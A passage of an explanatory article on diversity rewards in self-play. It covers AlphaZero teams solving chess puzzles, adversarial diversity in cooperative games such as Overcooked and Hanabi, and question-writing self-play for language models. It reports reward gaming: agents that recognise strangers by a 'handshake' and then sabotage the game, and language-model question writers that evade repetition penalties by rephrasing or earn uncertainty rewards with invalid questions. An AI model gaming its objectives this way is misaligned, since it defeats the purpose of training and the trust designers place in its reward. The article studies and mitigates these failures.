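### Someone solved it, but who?

The full-size team did not train on the puzzles. Besides the Penrose-type and Challenge sets, it was also tested on about 1,000 positions that assess long-term judgement, 200 that enthusiasts had collected on the Talkchess forum because programs struggled with them, and 560 hard ones from the website Lichess. The table shows the percentage solved with 100 million simulations per position. In the last column, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the ten players solved it.

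| Puzzles | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's chosen player | Any player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term judgement | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| Challenge | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| Penrose-type | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Talkchess | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Lichess | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |

The full-size AlphaZero solved 45.3 per cent of the Penrose-type positions, compared with 3.64 per cent for the small version. Most of that improvement came from more training, because the full-size version solved 40.9 per cent with only a million simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* compares systems of different sizes when it contrasts AlphaZero's score of under 4 per cent with the team's score of more than half. At full size, the team led by less than 10 percentage points when a solution from any player counts,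 and by about 4 points when only the solution from the player the team chose counts.

The team can't look up past results for a new puzzle, so it has all ten players search the position and compares their estimates of the result. As in the matches, it keeps the players whose estimates are close to the highest and chooses the most cautious of them. With this method, the team solved 9 percentage points more of the Talkchess puzzles than player 0 did, but the method made no real difference on the Challenge and Penrose-type sets.

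With a shorter search of a million simulations, the team could do worse than AlphaZero when it had to choose one player. On the Challenge set, 40 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one player, but the chosen player solved only 17.8 per cent, compared with 28.9 per cent for AlphaZero. The set is so small that each puzzle counts for nearly 7 percentage points, so the exact figures mean little, but they do show that the team can choose a player that gets a puzzle wrong when another player has solved it.

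A simple vote would not reliably solve the problem. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which studies teams of a human-like chess player and a trained network, cites the jury theorem. Under this theorem, a majority vote is right more often than any single voter if each voter is right at least half the time. On the hardest puzzles, most players are wrong, so the team needs to recognise the exception. Zahavy and colleagues also tried choosing a player before searching, which would save a lot of computation, but the results were no better than player 0's. Switching between players within one search did worse.

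Searching with all ten players also takes about ten times as much computation as searching with one, so the comparison with a single AlphaZero is not entirely fair. To address this, Zahavy and colleagues had player 0 search the same puzzle several times, with different random choices, and treated the attempts as a team. In tests with the small version, which has only five players, groups of different players solved more Lichess puzzles than the same number of attempts by player 0. This agrees with earlier Go experiments, mentioned in *Transcendence* (2024), in which varied teams beat uniform teams of individually stronger players.

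Variety also helped without the side reward. In the small version, three AlphaZero networks that differed only in their random starting points solved more puzzles together than one did. Three diverse teams did considerably better, though they had fifteen players in total and the AlphaZero group had three. Training a whole team takes no more compute than training a single AlphaZero, while training three AlphaZero networks takes three times as much.

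Given a comparable amount of time, Stockfish 15, a leading conventional chess program, still solved more puzzles than the team's chosen player in all five sets. The researchers wanted to measure what diversity adds to AlphaZero, not to beat Stockfish.

### The spinning top

The team was most diverse with a moderate amount of search. Its opening moves varied most with 400 simulations, and on the Lichess puzzles, extra players helped most with 625. Zahavy and colleagues offer the spinning-top hypothesis from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* as one explanation.

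In this picture, height stands for strength, and width for the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. The spinning top is narrow at its base because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of play have their own strengths and weaknesses, and narrow again near perfect play. To measure the width, the researchers take a sample of strategies and find the equilibrium of a game among them. The strategies used in that equilibrium form the first cluster. The researchers then remove that cluster and repeat the process until no strategies are left. In samples from nine real games, the largest clusters were those of middling strength.

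*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) found the same shape using over a billion online games between people. Cycles were most common at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The hypothesis does not explain the peak at 400 simulations very convincingly. AlphaZero with 400 simulations is presumably much stronger than a human player rated 1600, so it is "in the middle" only among versions of AlphaZero. The hypothesis is also about cycles of players who each beat the next, and ten players can choose different moves without forming such a cycle. Zahavy and colleagues' other explanation, that the team used 400 simulations per move throughout training, seems more likely. The bonus was therefore measured on games played at that level, and the players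 may have learned to differ mainly under those conditions. Training another team with, say, 100 simulations per move would show whether the peak depends on the number used in training.

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that language models playing games also chose from fewer moves when they reasoned before answering, and that better play could not fully explain this. Training them on several good moves for the same position preserved some of the variety. The fall from 2.45 to 1.65 moves in chess might likewise have causes other than players agreeing on the best move.

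The spinning top is more useful for explaining why Zahavy and colleagues found no clear advantage for any of six ways of choosing training opponents, including self-play, a uniform mixture and several forms of PSRO. They suggest that chess is transitive and so doesn't need elaborate opponent selection. Sanjaya and colleagues, however, conclude from their simulations that training for chess needs large and diverse populations.

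Both can be right about different parts of the spinning top. A weak learner must pass through the wide middle, where it may cycle among strategies unless it faces varied opponents. A program with good search starts much higher, where there are fewer cycles. On this view, AlphaZero had little to gain from opponents that countered its style, but could still gain from teammates that reached unfamiliar positions.

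### Later work: varying the positions

More recent chess research has looked for variety in positions and moves more than in players. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, whose group includes several members of the AlphaZero project, trained a model to compose puzzles. They rewarded it for puzzles with a single, counter-intuitive solution, judged by statistics from a chess program's search, and added a filter to encourage diversity. Expert reviewers considered some of the puzzles as creative as published compositions.

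*Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) shows how a reward for randomness can fail to produce variety. One version of its puzzle generator had a large bonus for unpredictable output. It produced counter-intuitive puzzles more often than the other version, but they were considerably less varied, which made it less useful in practice. The other version received part of the solution's first move as an instruction, chosen at random, and didn't need such a large bonus. The two versions also used different filters, so the instruction may not fully explain the difference. Giving the generator a random instruction is similar to the approach in AlphaStar, which kept one network varied by giving it a different human plan for each game.

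*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) also argues against rewarding randomness in networks that play chess without searching, because a bonus for unpredictable moves encourages bad moves along with good ones. Its method instead trains the network to keep some probability on every move that a search rates as promising. This is similar to AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play, except that the reference distribution comes from a search. The paper warns that openings could still narrow during training, because every new game starts from the normal position, and recommends random starting positions as a safeguard.

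Choosing the starting positions more carefully may be an easier way to reach what self-play misses. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) restarts AlphaZero's practice games from the positions it estimates to be most worth exploring. In board games such as Go, Hex and Othello, it first favoured positions 20 to 39 moves into the game, then earlier ones as the program improved. This extends the idea of practising from puzzles, but nobody has to collect them. If unfamiliar positions are AlphaZero's main weakness, the method addresses that weakness without rewarding any player for being different. Comparing it with a diverse team on the same puzzles would show how much the side reward adds beyond the benefit of a wider range of positions.

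## Rewarding incompatible strategies, and the self-sabotage it causes

In a cooperative game, where the players share one reward, a difference in strategy can stop them from achieving anything. A common test is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They cook onions in a pot, then plate and deliver the soup. An agent that has only received onions from its right may not react when a new partner brings them from the left.

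A *convention* is an arbitrary way of coordinating, such as always passing onions on the right. Self-play usually teaches an agent only one. To train an agent that can adapt, designers want it to practise with partners that follow different conventions, so they need to tell when two conventions really differ.

### Low cross-play as a measure of difference

Comparing actions can make policies look more different than they are, as with the idle football player. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two teams of cooks that divide the work in the same way but take different routes around the kitchen. A cook from one team could join the other without any loss in performance.

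Cross-play avoids this mistake by pairing policies that were not trained together. If the mixed team scores as well as the original teams, the difference in routes doesn't matter, but if it scores badly, the two conventions are incompatible.

*Adversarial diversity* uses this as a training objective. Each policy in the population tries to maximise:

**score with its own partner − λ × average score with the other policies**

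*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn et al., 2023) reports that training for incompatibility found more solutions than other methods in several cooperative games. An agent trained with the resulting partners was also more robust in a multi-recipe version of Overcooked.

Sarkar and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Suppose a future partner will follow a new convention with probability p, and the best existing agent is available to play with it. Adding the new convention to the pool raises the expected score by at least p times the gap between the convention's score with itself and its best score with an existing agent. If p is 10 per cent and those scores are 100 and 20, the gain is at least 8 points. But designers rarely know p, so the training objective leaves it out. A policy can then score very highly on the objective even if no real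 partner would ever follow it.

### Recognising a stranger

In a cooperative game, adversarial diversity rewards an agent for doing badly with partners other than its own. The agent can earn this reward without learning a new strategy, by cooperating with its own partner and refusing to cooperate with anyone else.

To do so, the agent has to recognise its partner, using a signal that Sarkar and colleagues call a *handshake*. For example, a cook might start by leaving a plate in an odd place. Its own partner has learned to pick the plate up, while a stranger keeps fetching onions. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook does nothing for the rest of the game. The handshake takes little time, so the score with its own partner hardly changes, but the cross-play score collapses.

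Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage*, meaning that an agent acts against its own interests in the game because another objective rewards it for doing so. They show that it can also ruin adversarial training, in which one agent looks for another's weaknesses so that the second can correct them. Here is a version of their example. The victim chooses a row, the adversary chooses a column, and both receive the payoff shown:

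| | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The adversary is trained to minimise the victim's reward, so it always chooses E. Both players then get −1 whatever the victim does, so the victim has nothing to learn. If the adversary could choose only C or D, it would answer A with D, and the victim would learn to play B more often. The victim would end up choosing A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average reward of 0.5.

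### Hiding the partner's identity

Early fixes tried to keep agents from knowing whether they were playing with their own partner. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. In Hanabi, two players build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card, up to 25. They see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints about colour or number. They lose a life when either plays a card that doesn't fit, and losing all three lives reduces the score to zero, so an agent can easily sabotage the game.

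The ADVERSITY method trains a new agent to be incompatible with an existing one. The agent plays through a game but learns from simulated continuations. At each step, the program draws hidden cards that are consistent with what the agent has seen, and it usually uses a copy of the new agent as the partner. With probability λ, it instead uses the existing agent as the partner, reverses the sign of the reward, and draws the cards as if the existing agent had made all the earlier moves. The same history can lead to either partner, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to sabotage the game.

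Training has seven levels. λ starts at 0.25 and reaches zero by the fifth, so the last levels reward only winning. Cui and colleagues compared ADVERSITY with a plain version that rewarded the agent for low scores over whole games with the existing agent. They counted a sabotage each time an agent played a card that it could tell was unplayable:

| Existing agent | Score with it, plain | Score with it, ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game, plain | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
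| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers number hints | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Prefers colour hints | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Imitates human games | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| Trained by off-belief learning | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

Both methods produced agents that scored about 24 with their own partners. The plain version's agents sabotaged games to get the cross-play scores that make it look better at producing diversity. They also sabotaged 1.57 times per game when playing with agents they had not trained against. ADVERSITY's rate was close to 0.057, the rate caused by mistakes and risky bets when ordinary agents trained by off-belief learning, the method on which ADVERSITY is based, played in self-play.

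ADVERSITY also found real alternatives. When the existing agent preferred number hints, the new agents consistently used colour hints to point out playable cards. In this case, agents from separate training runs scored 24.09 with one another, compared with 0.64 for the plain version. The agents trained to differ from the off-belief agent were much less consistent, scoring 8.33 between runs. Cui and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the large amount of computation it needs.

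ADVERSITY depends on hidden information, because the program has to generate another explanation for what the agent has seen. Both cooks in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, so Sarkar and colleagues developed *mixed-play* instead. A practice game begins with actions drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, then switches without notice to pure self-play. Only the second part counts towards the mixed-play score. A cook whose plate is ignored can no longer infer that it should sabotage the game, because self-play may be about to begin.

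Their full method, CoMeDi, maximises the self-play score, minus α times the cross-play score, plus β times the mixed-play score. They tested different values of β in a game where two players stand on a line of five spaces. Both must move on every turn, and they earn a high reward for landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The researchers trained one convention by ordinary self-play and a second to be incompatible with it:

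| β | Self-play | Cross-play | Games with a step off the line | Games identical to the first convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

The last two columns describe cross-play games. At β = 0.5, the second convention earned the maximum self-play score without stepping off the line. A higher β made it partly copy the first convention, so this fix adds another weight to tune.

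Sarkar and colleagues also trained an adaptable Overcooked agent on a pool of eight CoMeDi conventions and tested it with 25 people. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for an agent whose pool had no mixed-play and 2.08 for a self-play agent. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25. The self-play agent scored lowest even though most users' play resembled the self-play convention more often than any other. The larger pool probably helped mainly when people departed from that convention, which they all did at times. The agent trained without mixed-play also outscored the self-play agent, which suggests that a pool can be useful even if some of its members sabotage.

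### Sabotage without recognition

Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity doesn't solve the underlying problem. In this game, the players choose at the same time and observe nothing beforehand:

| | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Column D is worse than C whatever the row player does, so a player maximising the shared reward would never choose it. Suppose adversarial diversity trains two pairs, each with a row player and a column player. The sensible solution is for one pair to play A and C and the other to play B and E. Each pair then earns 1, and combining the row player from one pair with the column player from the other earns 0.

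If the first column player switches from C to D, its own pair loses only 0.1, but the mixed pair that plays B and D falls to −1. The total objective is then:

| Pairs | Total self-play | Total cross-play | Objective at λ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A with C, B with E | 2.0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| A with D, B with E | 1.9 | −1 | 2.15 |

D is the better choice at any λ above 0.1, and Lauffer and colleagues use λ = 0.25 in their experiments. The agent plays D with everyone, so it doesn't need a handshake, and confusing it about its partner's identity makes no difference.

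Mixed-play could prevent this sabotage only in a limited sense. A game with one move has no earlier phase to mix, so the mixed-play score just counts the self-play score again. A large enough β would favour C, but so would lowering λ below 0.1, because either change makes the reward for difference too small to justify a loss of 0.1.

### How rational policy gradient works

Lauffer and colleagues propose restricting an agent to learning policies that are a best response to at least one policy its partner could follow. C passes because it is the best response to A, and E passes because it is the best response to B. D fails because C is always better.

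Checking a large neural network against every possible partner would be impractical. Their training method, *rational policy gradient*, gives each agent with an adversarial objective a special training partner called a *manipulator*. The agent tries only to maximise its own reward with the manipulator, while the manipulator carries the adversarial objective and steers what the agent learns. One round works as follows:

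1. The program copies each agent and trains the copy for one or more steps to earn more reward with its manipulator.
2. It pairs the updated copies with one another and measures the adversarial objective, such as high self-play and low cross-play.
3. It calculates how a change in each manipulator would have changed what the copies learned, and adjusts the manipulators to improve that objective.
4. It trains each original agent for one step with its manipulator, again to maximise the agent's own reward.

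When training ends, the designers discard the manipulators and keep the agents.

In the last game, suppose a column player's manipulator chooses A with probability q. C then earns q on average, E earns 1 − q, and D earns 1.9q − 1. The agent learns C if q is above a half and E if it is below. D always earns less than C, by 1 − 0.9q, so the manipulator can't make the agent learn D, however much the adversarial objective would favour it.

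Step 3 takes the most computation. An ordinary gradient measures how changing a policy's parameters would change its reward. Updating the manipulator requires calculating how changing its parameters would alter the agent's gradient step, and how that step would then affect the adversarial objective. This calculation uses higher-order gradients, which are gradients taken through another agent's learning. The technique comes from earlier work on *opponent shaping*, in which an agent tries to influence what other agents learn.

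An agent trained only with its manipulator might behave haphazardly with anyone else, and the manipulator could exploit that to lower cross-play scores. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also train each agent with the partners used in the evaluation, typically with a weight of 5 to 20 per cent. Too much of this training removes the manipulator's influence.

### Whether low cross-play was real

The researchers tested the method in small matrix games, Overcooked, simplified Hanabi and STORM, a game in which agents collect coins on a grid. They compared it with ordinary self-play, CoMeDi and several adversarial methods without the constraint. In Overcooked's smallest kitchen, the scores were:

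| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

On the usual measure, the first two methods found incompatible strategies and the third found none. But in recordings, agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner, so the partner could not finish a dish. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen allows very little real diversity.

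That conclusion may be too strong. In the same kitchen, a rational policy that walks anticlockwise scores only 4.6 with a self-play agent that relies on clockwise movement. So there are at least two incompatible ways to move, but an agent that can adapt to either direction works well with both. Cross-play scores depend on how flexible the agents are as well as how much their usual strategies differ. The practice with other agents may have helped produce the score of 240, since it rewarded members of the population for working together.

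STORM gave clearer evidence of diversity. In this game, two agents collect red and green coins, then meet, and each shows a coin drawn at random from its collection. Both earn a point if the colours match. With rational policy gradient, one policy learned to collect red coins and the other green, so cross-play scores fell. They stayed above zero because the agents responded to a mismatch by collecting a coin of the other colour. CoMeDi reduced cross-play scores to zero. In a version with a square that took 0.1 points from both players for every turn either one stood on it, CoMeDi's agents learned to use the square to lower the score with partners they hadn't trained with. As the game on a line showed, CoMeDi's behaviour depends on its weights, so other settings might have produced less sabotage.

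Lauffer and colleagues trained five pairs of agents with rational policy gradient, then tested agents from different runs, which had never practised together, over 1,000 games per pairing. In Overcooked, these agents cooperated better on average than those from self-play or plain adversarial diversity. In one kitchen, where one cook must pass onions to the other, self-play agents trained with different amounts of randomness could not work together at all, while agents trained with rational policy gradient did almost perfectly with any partner when they received the onions. The advantage was less consistent in Hanabi, where self-play with more randomness also did well.

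Adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play because it trained twice as many agents. Adding rational policy gradient roughly tripled that time, to about six times that of self-play. Estimates of the higher-order gradients are also noisy, so the method needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that it always converges to policies that satisfy the constraint.

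### What the constraint permits

In a zero-sum game, the constraint doesn't change adversarial training. An adversary that minimises the victim's reward also maximises its own, so its policy is already a best response to the victim. In rock-paper-scissors, both versions of adversarial training behaved much the same, with the players cycling through the three throws. However, the constraint should rule out deliberately losing for a diversity bonus, since an action that always forfeits is not a best response to anything. But Lauffer and colleagues used their diversity method only in cooperative games.

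A policy can satisfy the constraint and still harm its partner. In the game of chicken, for example, each player can yield or stand firm. If both stand firm, each loses 10. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. Standing firm is the best response to a player who yields, so the constraint permits it. The adversary always stood firm with or without the constraint, and the victim learned to yield.

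The constraint can also exclude policies that real partners might follow. In another of their games, both players earn 1 whenever the column player chooses E, and 0.9 if they coordinate on A with C or on B with D. Adversarial diversity finds the two slightly worse conventions, while rational policy gradient finds only E. Under the constraint, a loss of 0.1 counts as irrational, but people often settle on workable habits that are not optimal, and an agent might need to practise with partners who do this. The minimum score that Zahavy and colleagues used for walking figures could allow such a loss, though it would also allow small acts of sabotage like D.

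### Any-Play: rewarding recognisable styles

*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) encourages diverse strategies without rewarding agents for failing with others. At the start of each training game, the program gives one player a random number that selects a style. Its partner must infer the number from what it observes. Both receive the game reward plus λ ln(p), where p is the probability the partner assigns to the correct style. With 16 styles, a partner that considers them all equally likely adds −2.77λ to the reward, while one that is certain of the correct style adds nothing. The first player therefore benefits from playing in recognisably different ways, and its partner gets practice in adapting to them.

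The players can earn the reward without learning useful variety, even though neither has any reason to lower the other's score. In a small guessing game, player 1 sees either a cat or a dog, and player 2 guesses which. Player 1 can leave, send a 0 or a 1, or give up 5 points to reveal the animal. With four styles, player 1's four actions came to signal only the style, not the animal. Player 2 learned to trust only the reveal, which happens to be the right policy with a stranger whose code it doesn't know. With two, three, five or six styles, agents from separate runs still misunderstood one another in some pairings.

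Lucas and Allen's main test was Hanabi, with 128 agents from nine training methods and 2,500 games per pairing. They added Any-Play to a self-play method that also trains agents to predict hidden information:

| Training | With its own partner | Separate run, same method | Other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| Underlying self-play method | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
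| Underlying method with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

Any-Play lowered the agent's score with its own partner by 1.6 points and raised its score with partners from other methods by 1.1, to 14.2. That was the highest score of the nine methods in the last column, but still far below what agents achieve with a familiar partner. Many of the test partners also came from closely related methods. With partners from three methods that were not designed for unfamiliar partners, Any-Play scored only 7.4, compared with 5.9 for the underlying method.

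## Novelty rewards in language-model self-play

Researchers have also adapted self-play to large language models, mostly to improve their mathematical reasoning. One copy of the model writes problems and another solves them, so the system needs few or no human-written problems. The writer determines what the solver practises, much as the league of opponents did for AlphaStar. If the writer keeps producing the same few kinds of problem, the solver may stop improving or get worse.

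### How one model sets problems for another

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, build on R-Zero, a 2025 system that trains on mathematics without human answers. Both roles start from the same model, and each round has two phases:

1. The writer trains while the solver's weights stay fixed. The solver answers each new question several times, and the program finds the share, s, of answers that match the most common one. The writer's reward is s or 1 − s, whichever is smaller.
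2. The solver trains while the writer's weights stay fixed. The program keeps questions with middling agreement, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the solver for giving it.

If all ten of the solver's answers agree, the writer gets no reward. If five agree, it gets 0.5, the maximum. If all ten differ, s is 0.1 and so is the reward. The two roles are therefore only partly in competition. A writer that set impossible problems would defeat the solver every time but earn little if the wrong answers were scattered. Once the solver masters a type of question, the writer has to find another type to earn reward.

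In some systems, the task writer and the solver compete more directly. In *J-Zero* (2026), a third model scores the solver's answers, and the writer gets a higher reward when those scores are low. Its reward also includes terms for varied and well-formed tasks. The paper calls this "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum".

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) points out a weakness of rewarding uncertainty. A confident solver gives the same answer every time, so the writer gets no reward, even if the question is hard and the confidence comes from a bias. The paper proposes rewarding disagreement among several different solvers, and reports an average improvement of 1.34 points on competition mathematics. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a related failure. When the solver became almost deterministic, it solved most problems either always or never, and the writer got no reward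 for either kind.

### The diversity illusion

R-Zero penalizes repetition. It groups the questions in a training batch by shared wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If 20 of 100 questions fall into one group, the reward for each of them drops by 0.2.

Li, He and colleagues found that this repetition penalty fell during training while other measures of repetition rose. They call this the *diversity illusion*. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the writer can repeat questions from earlier rounds. It also compares only wording, so the writer can avoid it by rephrasing.

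Two questions from their generated collection show the effect of rephrasing. One asks how many ways there are to paint ten houses in a row red, blue or green if no neighbours may match. In the other, a mayor chooses from ten colours for twenty numbered houses, and no two consecutive houses may match. The same reasoning solves both, because the first house can have any colour and each later house can have any except the previous one's. The answers are 3 × 2⁹ and 10 × 9¹⁹. The differences between the questions are real but unimportant, as with the idle football player's random actions.

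R-Diverse compares the skills that questions require. A code-writing model turns each question into a short Python function that would solve it. The function uses neutral letters instead of names such as "apple" and keeps the numbers separate from the calculation. Another network converts the function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar functions. The similarity between two questions is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

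The writer's reward is then:

**solver uncertainty − repetition within the round − similarity to earlier rounds**

Both penalties use the skill-based measure and have a weight of 1. For the second penalty, the program stores the questions that passed the difficulty filter in earlier rounds and compares each new question with them. The penalty is half the amount, if any, by which the new question's similarity to its nearest stored neighbour exceeds 0.5, plus half the amount, if any, by which its average similarity to all stored questions exceeds 0.25. For example, a nearest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 give a penalty of 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is half of the largest possible uncertainty reward.

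The average discourages questions in well-covered areas, even if they don't copy any one earlier question. But an exact copy of an old question would lose only 0.25 if the old question resembled little else in the store, and the copy could still earn a reward if the solver remained unsure of the answer.

### What R-Diverse gained

Li, He and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks, from school problems to olympiad questions, and three of general reasoning. These are the average mathematics scores, in per cent:

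| | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-play | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

The reported gains of 3.5 and 1.8 points over R-Zero come from comparing five rounds of R-Diverse with three of R-Zero. After three rounds each, the lead was only 1.6 and 0.7 points. The bigger difference is that R-Diverse kept improving when R-Zero had started to decline. On an average that gives mathematics the same weight as each general benchmark, R-Diverse led by about 2 points at both model sizes.

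The researchers also removed parts of the method from the smaller model:

| Version | Mathematics score |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 52.6 |
| No practice on stored questions | 51.2 |
| No penalty for the nearest stored question | 50.6 |
| No penalty for average similarity to stored questions | 50.6 |
| Neither of those penalties | 49.9 |
| No penalties based on the store and no practice on it | 49.6 |
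| No skill-based comparison | 50.5 |

The memory of earlier rounds mattered most. Part of the benefit arose because the solver took 30 per cent of its training questions from this memory, which made it less likely to forget old skills. The table does not report a version without the penalty for repetition within a round, so that penalty's contribution is unknown.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also judged whether each new question duplicated any of the three nearest earlier questions. The share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 per cent during training for R-Zero and fell from 59 to 53 per cent for R-Diverse. GPT-4o was instructed to treat any two questions with the same core technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so these shares are probably too high, but the opposite trends are still informative. The extra variety did not make the questions easier, as the solver from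 round one answered 55 per cent of that round's questions and 41 per cent of those from round five.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found a much smaller advantage in *Questioning the Questions*. They ran both methods on the 4-billion-parameter model and reported the best of five rounds for each. R-Zero scored 49.1, almost the same as before, but R-Diverse scored only 49.8. On a model from the Llama family, R-Zero scored 28.3 and R-Diverse 28.6. Li, Huang and colleagues developed a competing method, and their score for the untrained Qwen3 model was 3.6 points higher than in the R-Diverse paper, so the two sets of tests differ somewhat. Still, the size of R-Diverse's gain is uncertain.

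### Varied questions with no answer

Li, Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero also declined because fewer of its questions were valid. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, to check 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth, and was only 27.6 per cent among those that passed R-Zero's filter. The invalid questions had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or similar faults.

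The filter makes the problem worse because an ambiguous question tends to split the solver's answers, which makes it look suitably difficult. The uncertainty reward can favour faulty questions for the same reason. The mayor's question has such a fault because its original wording gives every house a "unique" colour, which is impossible with ten colours and twenty houses. R-Diverse's skill measure is not designed to detect these faults, since the code-writing model is instructed to infer the likely intention and not to complain.

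To measure the harm from invalid questions, Li, Huang and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The solver trained on the repaired set scored 49.9 on mathematics, and the other scored 46.5. A question writer can therefore earn a novelty reward for questions that harm the solver, much as a game-playing agent can earn one by losing in new ways.

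### Checking the questions or adjusting the rewards

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is better to check the writer's output or adjust the rewards. In their main task, the writer produces a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. The check runs the program twice and accepts it only if it works and gives the same output both times. The writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, so an unanswerable question can earn the maximum.

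The researchers trained some solvers to match the program's real output, and others only to match their own other answers to the same question. They also varied whether the writer's reward used the real output or the output the writer claimed. To check that the results weren't due to peculiarities of Python, they repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every accepted program gives exactly one whole number. The table shows the solver's accuracy, which started at about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

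| Basis of the solver's reward | Python, with check | Python, no check | Small language, with check | Small language, no check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real output | 0.71 | 0.002–0.006 | 0.61 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.67 | 0.002–0.007 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.18–0.38 |

Every reward worked with the check. Without it, solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, correct or not. Rewarding the real output did not help in Python, because the writer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on incidental factors such as random ordering.

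When the solver's reward depended on agreement, giving the writer access to real outputs even sped up the collapse. Pu and colleagues think this is because the writer then produced cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer.

They conclude that a strict check is enough for stability and that no reward they tried is enough without one. Results in the small language qualify the second conclusion, because solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting level there without a check, although they did not clearly learn.

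A check that let some failed programs through also caused problems that were easy to miss. In runs where neither role's reward used real outputs, admitting 5 per cent of the failed programs left test accuracy at about 0.67, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its correctness in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.65 with 20 per cent admitted, but fell to 0.004 with 40 per cent. Even then, an average over several kinds of test remained slightly above its starting level, so the average alone would not have revealed the collapse.

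However, the check does not help the writer produce novel questions. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the writer's questions entered the training set, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored ones. Pu and colleagues did not test a novelty reward. They suggest planning the sequence of tasks better or adding tasks from outside.

### Rewarding novelty only in sound questions

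Validity checks can be combined with novelty rewards. Mathematics questions usually can't be checked by running a program, so R-Quest, a method from Li, Huang and colleagues, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. The question writer loses reward if more than half of nine replies reject a question. Otherwise, it gets the usual reward for uncertainty only if the question also passes a novelty check.

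The novelty check uses a fixed copy of the original model to compare the question with eight others from the same batch, and the question loses the reward if any of them is of the same type. If 10 per cent of the batch is of that type, the question has about a 43 per cent chance of passing (0.9⁸). At 30 per cent, the chance is about 6 per cent (0.7⁸). A few related questions can therefore still be rewarded, but a dominant type receives very little reward. Comparing wording alone would have been an unreliable way to detect repeated types. In R-Zero's fifth round, three types made up 59.5 per cent of a sample, and the wording-based method split the largest type into 22 groups.

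R-Quest's best score in five rounds was 51.6. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.8 points above the untrained model, while R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. Unlike R-Zero, R-Quest needs labels from a stronger model at the start, so part of its gain may come from that model.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, makes novelty conditional by multiplying instead of adding. The method, called Prism, sorts questions into 128 groups by meaning, based on an existing collection of about 12,500 problems, and counts how often the writer has visited each group. The reward is:

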